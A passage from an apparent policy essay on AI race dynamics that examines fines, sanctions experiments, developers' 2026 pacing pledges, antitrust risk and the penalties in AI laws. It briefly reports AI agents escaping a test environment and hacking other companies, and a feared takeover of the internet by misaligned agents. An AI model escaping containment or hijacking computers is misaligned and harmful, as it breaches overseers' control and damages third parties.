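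Their failure to respond counts against the condition, but a setback differs from a fine in three ways. Nobody imposed it for breaking a rule, so players had no particular reason to expect others to avoid unsafe moves. It also fell only on players who won or tied, so those who were behind faced no setback unless they caught up, whereas a regulator can fine a company that is losing the race. And the risk of a setback grew with each unsafe move, so the first added little, while a law can impose a full penalty for a single violation. A fine would probably have restrained the lagging players more.

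### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the models' rate of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Opus 5's rate was 33 percent.

GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54 percent looks the most human, but it seems to have reached that average differently. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each group's next move. The rival's last move supplied 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

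Each AI model also played more uniformly than people did. The human players showed all eleven of the common patterns of play that the researchers found, while every sequence of moves by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. In the models tested for this, a prompt describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own appetite for risk had made no measurable difference.

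Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models would presumably do better on this test, but the narrow range of play appeared in much stronger models too. Pham and colleagues warn against treating language models as replacements for human participants. A government that used them to predict how people would respond to a new penalty could get very different answers depending on the model or prompt.

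### Punishment by other players

Experiments on punishment usually use a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two people. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play one in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group received 1.6 in total. Each player earned 20 if nobody contributed anything and 32 if everyone contributed everything. A player who kept everything while the others contributed everything earned 44.

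Every group played ten rounds like this and ten in which members could punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round and cost the punisher at least one token, with a higher price per point for giving many points to the same person. Everyone knew which round was the last, so if all players had cared only about money, they would never have punished anyone and would have contributed nothing, with or without the option to punish.

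| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

One group of four contributed nothing at all in its last round without punishment and everything in its last round with it.

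People's willingness to pay to punish others contradicts the assumption that they care only about their own earnings. However, the responses of those punished fit the deterrence condition well. In groups that stayed together, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. A player who kept everything while the others gave everything would lose about 30 tokens to that much punishment, compared with the 12 gained by not contributing.

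Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. An AI company might be less willing to pay for revenge than a student spending a few tokens, particularly if punishing a rival slowed its own work. In Han and colleagues' simulations, punishers could gradually die out. Ten rounds in a laboratory are too few to show whether the same would happen with people.

A much larger test found a smaller effect on contributions and a mixed effect on earnings. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 online participants, varying 14 features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could talk. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, and in the preregistered second wave, from 74 to 82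 percent. Even without punishment, players contributed far more than Fehr and Gächter's students had, which left less room for improvement.

Alsobay and colleagues compared earnings across versions of the game on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop could be chance (p = 0.056). The effect varied widely between versions. In the second wave, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could communicate.

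A legal fine would avoid part of the lost earnings because it transfers money, while punishment in the game destroys it. The range of results is also a problem for other experiments on sanctions. Most of them, including the others described here, used only one or two versions of a game, and a different group size or number of rounds might have changed their results considerably.

### Small fines, imposed and chosen

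In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) tested the deterrence condition more directly. At the University of St. Gallen, 102 students played a public goods game in groups of three. Each had 20 points, and every point in the common fund paid 0.5 to each member. Each player earned 30 if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed anything. A player who kept everything earned 40 if the other two gave everything, and one who gave everything earned 10 if the others gave nothing. These are ten times the payoffs in Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the students knew they would never play the same game twice.

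A law then required full contribution, and everyone who gave less was fined. Since a player always gains 10 by keeping everything, under the deterrence condition a fine of 4 should change nothing and a fine of 14 should bring full compliance. The experimenters imposed the law on 42 students, while the other 60 decided by majority vote within their groups whether to adopt it. The table gives average contributions as a share of the maximum.

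| | Law imposed by experimenters | Law decided by vote |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 30% | 19% (after a fine was voted down) |
| Fine of 4 | 38% | 64% |
| Fine of 14 | 93% | 96% |

The imposed fines worked almost exactly as the condition predicts. The difference between 30 and 38 percent was not statistically significant, and the larger fine nearly eliminated free riding. The exception was the small fine that players had chosen themselves, which raised contributions to 64 percent. Under that fine, 58 percent of players obeyed the law in full, although each would have earned 6 points more by breaking it.

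Players contributed more when the small fine passed, whichever way they had voted. Those who had voted against it contributed 68 percent, slightly more than the 62 percent from those who had voted for it. When it failed, contributions were 23 and 17 percent. These figures do not fit the explanation that cooperative people both vote for fines and contribute more. Instead, the players' expectations changed. They expected the other two members to contribute about 25 percent of the maximum if neither had voted for the law, and about 95 percent if both had.

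Many people contribute if they expect others to do the same. For them, a game with the monetary payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma can be an assurance game once their other motives are included, and the vote gave them confidence that others would contribute. A small penalty that frontier developers had openly supported might therefore achieve more than the same penalty imposed on them. Half of the students voted for the small fine, so such support is possible even when the fine costs its supporters money.

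However, the vote was weaker evidence of good intentions than players thought, because even a player who planned to contribute nothing had a reason to want the law. The average contribution was 8.4 points higher when the small fine passed than when it failed. A free rider's share of the increase from two other members would also have been 8.4 points, leaving a gain of 4.4 after the fine of 4. Players could not discover this in a single round. Over many rounds, they might have learned to trust the vote less, just as contributions without punishment fell over time in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. The advantage of voting for the small fine over having it imposed was also only just significant (p = 0.044), in a comparison of 36 students with 42.

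### A fine that increased the violation

In 1998, a small fine for late pick-up led parents at Israeli day-care centres to arrive late more often. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for parents more than ten minutes late. They removed it after week 16. The figures below are averages calculated from each centre's results.

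| Late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The 10-shekel fine was small. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine would have paid for 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. A parent who made this comparison could regard the fine as a fair charge for extra care. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise the familiar reading of the study that the fine turned the teacher's time into something to buy and weakened parents' sense of obligation. This reading resembles Cooter's distinction between a price and a sanction.

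Gneezy and Rustichini favour an explanation based on what parents learned. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often, and a centre might even have refused to keep their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they would face. Lateness rose over several weeks, as if parents were testing this, and stayed high after the fine ended because they still had no reason to expect anything worse.

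If that is right, the study contradicts the simple prediction that adding a fine reduces violations but is compatible with the deterrence condition. The fine raised the certain cost of being late, but it may have lowered the penalty parents expected for being late often. Gneezy and Rustichini think a very large fine would probably have deterred everyone.

The same could happen with an AI law. A law with a low maximum fine might reassure a developer that now fears a drastic but unspecified government reaction to a reckless release. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by reserving a more serious measure for repeated violations, such as a stop order, the counterpart of excluding the child.

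### Groups that settle on the worse equilibrium

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment on how groups miss the better equilibrium of an assurance game. Each member of a group chooses a level of effort from 1 to 7. Everyone benefits if the lowest choice in the group is high, but effort above the lowest choice is wasted. The game has seven equilibria, one for each level, as explained in a teaching note by MobLab, a company that makes economics games for classrooms. Everyone does best if all choose 7, but that is also the riskiest choice. Large groups consistently failed to coordinate on it, although no member could have gained by undercutting the others.

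Group size matters, for example, in a game where each player earns 6 points plus twice the lowest choice in the group, minus their own choice. Everyone earns 13 points if all choose 7, and 7 points if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only 1 point. If the others will all choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 earns more on average than choosing 1 only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. A player with one partner therefore needs to be 50 percent confident that the partner will choose 7. If partners decide independently, a player with four needs to be 84 percent confident in each, and a player with fourteen needs to be 95 percent confident in each. Myung and Romero (2013) note that earlier experiments typically found coordination harder in larger groups.

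Safety in an AI race has a similar structure if the danger depends mainly on the least careful developer. The small number of frontier developers helps, but a group of five still needs a great deal of trust in one another. Even a modest fine would reduce the trust needed. In the example, a fine of 3, certain to be imposed for choosing anything below 7, would lower the confidence needed in each of four partners from 84 to 71 percent.

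### From students to companies

These participants played for a few pounds or dollars, and most decided alone within minutes. A frontier developer has months to decide, a board, and lawyers who can estimate the chance of a fine, so it should follow the deterrence condition more closely than students do, whether that means obeying a rule or breaking it. The near-total compliance under Tyran and Feld's larger fine is probably the result most likely to apply to developers, provided that the real penalty exceeds the real gain. But that fine was certain, immediate and impossible to appeal. A company's lawyers can make a fine less likely, smaller or later, so the same ratio of fine to gain would deter a company less.

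The students' high compliance with the small fine they had voted for may transfer less well to AI developers. Students who obeyed it gave up 6 points of their own, while executives who obeyed an unprofitable rule would give up their investors' money. Executives might still obey if they personally cared about safety, feared for their reputation or worried about losing staff. But investors and directors could replace an executive who sacrificed too much, and no student faced that threat.

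The lesson from the day-care centres depends on which explanation is correct. Guilt towards a teacher has no obvious equivalent in a company's dealings with a regulator. But companies study what governments are likely to do to them, and their lawyers would learn from a weak first penalty just as parents would.

The result of the AI race experiment is the hardest to apply to real developers. Its players may have misjudged the odds, and 27 of the people recruited failed a test on the rules even after five attempts. Professional analysts would make fewer such mistakes. But the screen showed players their exact risk in every round, an advantage that no developer has. Developers have to estimate the danger of their own models, and those who want to race can choose estimates that favour racing.

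## What AI developers did under voluntary restraint

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a developer races if it expects its rivals to race. We can therefore infer which game it is in from its conduct only when it knows that its rivals are holding back. In 2026, developers dropped one safety pledge, called for a joint slowdown and announced delays of their own, so that year is a good one to search for such a case.

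### Pledges that depended on rivals

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train a model without adequate safeguards, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping would help nobody.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's requirements for models with dangerous capabilities, lets the company adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

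Both companies were avoiding S, the payoff for restraining alone. S is lower than P, the payoff when neither restrains, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so neither decision helps show which of those two games the companies were playing. Kaplan's reason counts against chicken, in which a company would rather restrain alone than join a race.

In June, Anthropic stated the same condition in reverse. It said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

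Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was meanwhile asking for a law. In a January essay, excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he argued that commercial competition would make it ever harder for companies to address the risks of autonomous AI, and that only legislation could solve this. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on aviation safety, with compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block or reverse a release. He added that Anthropic would put substantial money behind the proposal.

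### From the July statement to the White House Accord

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI company employees signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge would help companies in an assurance game, which may be racing only because they doubt one another, but not companies in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

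The first slowdown came in August, prompted more by an accident than by the statement. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

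On September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan for the whole industry. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

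The plan had three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first by itself. In the first, it would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third step was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

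Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said the shift towards safety would have a downside but would be worth it. He also promised that OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators.

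The reaction in Washington was less favorable. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported on September 13 in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The next day, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

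Two weeks later, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan noted, has no penalties or limit on speed. Deadlines were added in December. Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. A company could meet all of these deadlines without slowing its training.

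In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements matter because a developer can hide what its unreleased models can do. Although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators inside a company can correct for that, but they cannot report a breach of an agreed pace until developers agree on one.

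AI developers have been slow to agree on a pace. In October, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone get every frontier developer to do it the same way. OpenAI has since suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Amodei gave OpenAI credit for the idea. A shared measure would at least let two companies specify what they were agreeing to.

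### Whether anyone delayed a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The September endorsements did not stop the leading companies from releasing stronger models that autumn. The releases broke no promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and no company had agreed to a limit that a new model could exceed.

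Two companies delayed training during the year. *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes OpenAI's pause in the most detail. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks. When it announced the pause, some of the work had resumed, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman still expected to release the next model soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

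The pause had several causes. Besides the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. That finding triggered stricter internal requirements. A voluntary policy therefore seems to have contributed to the delay, although it was OpenAI's own policy and not a promise to its rivals. OpenAI also took on new, ongoing monitoring, which it estimated would use computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored work used.

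Some readers of the announcement doubted the official reason and suggested that "paused for safety" could become a respectable way to explain a training run that was going badly. Liu notes that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Investors had just learned that OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. Being that far behind would make a sincere pause a greater sacrifice, but it also gave OpenAI more use for an excuse. Its decision not to go public in 2026 could also have had either motive. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the company was waiting while it continued its safety work, but OpenAI had also just lost $12.3 billion in a quarter.

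Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. The delay runs until January, and he may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

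Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable.

These steps are the closest any developer came in 2026 to a delay that followed from the pacing promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents them as showing that Anthropic believes in the principles it wants written into law. Anthropic did not make them conditional on what its rivals did, and no other developer appears to have announced a matching delay by early December. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

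It is hard to judge how much Anthropic sacrificed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would give up half its lead. Investors seemed unworried, since the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. One morning's trading in a newly listed and volatile stock proves little, but it fits the view that customers and investors value security enough to accept some delay. If that view is right, Anthropic may have sacrificed little or nothing, and the delay would hardly count as restraint in the sense used here, which requires a sacrifice.

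A delay that a company undertakes alone, while it expects its rivals to race, fits neither game well. Anthropic and OpenAI may have delayed because the work was worth doing whatever their rivals did, as it would be if thieves were likely to steal the weights. They may also have hoped to improve their standing with regulators or staff. Amodei gives an explanation of this second kind, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If that is right, restraint brings in better recruits, which offsets part of what the company loses by it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to make it work, and that this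 pushes others to race as well.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier developer. Anthropic's wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. One would expect this gap if Anthropic preferred mutual restraint to a race and feared restraining itself alone. Players have both preferences in the prisoner's dilemma as well as in the assurance game.

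### When the law penalizes restraint

Developers who tried to close that gap by agreement could be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

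A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh benefits and harms. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that courts might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

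The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement but still ties one company's output to another's test results. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Felstead's main point is that the commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating that make a pause hold also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

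An antitrust penalty on an agreed slowdown lowers R in the payoff tables. In the assurance game used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0), an expected penalty of 0.5 would lower R to 3.5, and a company would need to be 80 percent confident that its rival will slow down, up from two-thirds, before slowing down itself. A penalty of 1.5 would lower R to 2.5, below T but still above P, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. With a penalty above 2, the companies would prefer racing to an agreed slowdown. S stays the same because a company that slows down alone breaks no law.

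By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under the Sherman Act over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

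The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and several executives praising the same essay is not enough to show that. The models released in November probably help the defendants, because companies that had secretly agreed to slow down would be less likely to release them. While the case is open, developers have a perverse incentive not to slow down together, because a visible joint slowdown would be evidence against them.

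### Whether developers need an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The case for an exemption is that companies can hardly reassure one another about a slowdown if their lawyers forbid them to discuss it. Amodei argues that coordinating their pace would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial position, which a company slowing down alone would risk.

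In an interview summarised in Wallstreetcn's *AI Giants' Calls to Slow Down Are Bargaining with the US Government*, Sacks argued that making products safe and predictable is a company's basic duty, and that it should not demand relief from antitrust or liability law in return. He would rely on product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing as critics of monopoly in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address AI safety.

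The two sides are partly talking about different things. Developers can secure their weights, admit evaluators or postpone a training run without anyone's permission, and in 2026 they did all three. So Altman is right about safety work, and Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself. But Sacks's advice asks each company to accept S and trust that the others will too. That works for precautions that benefit the company overall and for slowdowns that lose it little ground, but not for a slowdown large enough to give a rival the lead, which is the kind that would require an agreement.

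Felstead wants a narrow exemption, with conditions that keep it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion. He opposes a general one because suspicion of agreements between competitors is usually justified and the AI industry is already concentrated. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and they could specify in their guidance when a court should weigh a pause on its merits instead of condemning it outright. Federal enforcement policy does not bind state attorneys general, though, and private plaintiffs can sue without federal permission, as the September lawsuit shows.

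Felstead writes that if Congress required developers to stop at specified levels of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would remove the penalty for joint restraint and could add one for racing.

### The charge that pacing serves incumbents

A slowdown may benefit the companies that ask for it. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting established firms from challengers. Sacks describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly using safety to bargain with the government. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down.

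Part of this dispute is about the design of the rules. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Sacks objected in October to a bill he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model, and Sacks warned that this would eventually catch much smaller companies. A fixed threshold does have that effect as computing gets cheaper. The framework Amodei published in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers the objection if a law's final text defines "near" narrowly.

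A company seeking protection would be unlikely to make Amodei's other proposals. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, so a developer that obeyed the new rules could still be sued. Mowshowitz supports him on both points, though he is generally critical of Anthropic and thinks it only sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing.

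Still, what Anthropic gives up does not refute the charge, because a limit on everyone's speed tends to preserve the developers' current ranking, which benefits the leader most. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects anyway, because he does not want the industry to police itself. His argument supports having outsiders set the pace, and so favors a binding law over a private agreement.

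If the charge is right and Anthropic would profit from a joint slowdown, its R is high, and it is more likely to mean what it says about pausing if others pause. There is more reason to doubt the companies behind it, which have the most to gain by agreeing and then catching up, as in the "subversion" that Roussel and colleagues describe. Musk was in that position when he endorsed Amodei's plan. In 2023, he had signed an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months, and he announced xAI a few months later. Felstead notes that no developer paused in response to the letter, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

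### What "we will if they will" reveals

Aumann's argument implies that companies in both games have a reason to say they will pause if their rivals do, and they lose nothing by saying so. Such statements therefore don't show which game the companies are in, and neither does most of what developers did in 2026.

| Observation | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Says it will pause if others do | Expected | Expected |
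| Races while its rivals race | Expected | Expected |
| Asks for a law that binds everyone | Expected | Expected if trust is low |
| Slows down once all its rivals verifiably have | Not expected | Expected |
| Speeds up when it thinks nobody can see | Expected | Not expected if it trusts its rivals |
| Offers to pay a forfeit if it races while its rivals hold back | Not expected if it hopes to exploit them | Expected, if this would reassure them |

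The first three rows describe the statements of June, July and September; the removal of Anthropic's pledge; and Amodei's campaign for legislation. This evidence counts against a deadlock, at least for Anthropic. A company that preferred the race would have little reason to spend money lobbying for limits on itself, unless it expected the lobbying to fail or the limits to hurt its rivals more.

The forfeit in the last row is hypothetical. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with T = 4 and R = 3, suppose that a developer agreed to lose 2 if it raced while its rivals were verifiably holding back. Cheating would then earn it 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its word. A developer in an assurance game would lose nothing by making this offer, because it would never want to race alone. A developer that hoped to lure its rivals into slowing down while it raced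 would be giving up that advantage. The White House Accord contains no forfeit of this kind, and Anthropic can end its set of experiments whenever it likes, which is nearly the opposite of a forfeit. Negotiating forfeits with competitors would also raise the antitrust problem again, although a developer might be able to make the offer publicly and alone.

Letting in outside evaluators is weaker evidence of the same type. A developer that planned to cheat would be reluctant to let METR's staff work in its offices, so Anthropic's decision to do this before any rival had agreed to match it is some evidence that it does not plan to cheat. The strength of such evidence depends on whether the evaluators can report on the speed of development as well as on safety practices, and on how long OpenAI can delay what its evaluators publish.

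The most direct evidence would be a developer's response to a rival's restraint. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was a missed opportunity to observe one. OpenAI announced the pause after the two weeks were over, and competitors could not check whether the largest run was really on hold, so they had nothing reliable to respond to.

Anthropic's delay is a better test, because its rivals learned of it more than a month before it was due to end and METR already had people inside the company. If OpenAI, Google and SpaceX verifiably postponed comparable training runs during the delay, that would be strong evidence of an assurance game. If they continued training, the result would be harder to interpret. They might be in a prisoner's dilemma, or they might be willing to wait but unsure about one another, Chinese developers, or what Anthropic would do in January.

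## Penalties in AI laws measured against developers' revenue

Developers who doubt one another's pledges could rely on a law instead, if breaking it cost a developer more than the developer earned by doing so. In early December 2026, laws on frontier AI were in force in California and the European Union. New York and Illinois had passed laws that would start to apply in January 2027, and Congress was considering several bills. Their fines range from $1,000 a day to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

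### What each law punishes

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) allows the state attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation. A large developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report a serious safety incident, or makes a misleading statement about its risks or its compliance.

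The RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, penalizes the same four violations but raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after the first violation. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* adds a fifth violation, failing to have an independent audit. Both laws also forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of their owners and contacts. The fine is $1,000 a day, so a company that ignored the ban for a year would owe $365,000 plus any unpaid fees.

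Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for banned practices is 7 percent or €35 million, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. Both percentages exceed the fixed sums once turnover passes €500 million. The higher limit covers uses such as social scoring, so a developer that released a dangerous model without proper testing would normally face the 3 percent limit.

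| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What it punishes | Maximum fine | Stop order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 | The same, plus missing an audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No |
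| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or access, ignoring a requested measure | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Ban in force since February 2025 | Uses such as social scoring | 7% of turnover or €35 million | The use itself is illegal |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Breaking its safety duties | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Developers had to be able to shut models down |
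| Schatz-Warner bill | Introduced September 2026 | Breaking a federal safety board's standards | $250,000 per violation per day | None reported |

The starting dates for the state laws come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes the Schatz-Warner bill, which had no Senate committee vote scheduled by October, and a House draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed the House draft without adding federal penalties, a developer's expected penalty under the state laws could fall to zero.

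California and New York both considered much larger fines. California legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislature had passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, before the amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, tied its fines to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. At a cost of $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

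### Rules that developers write for themselves

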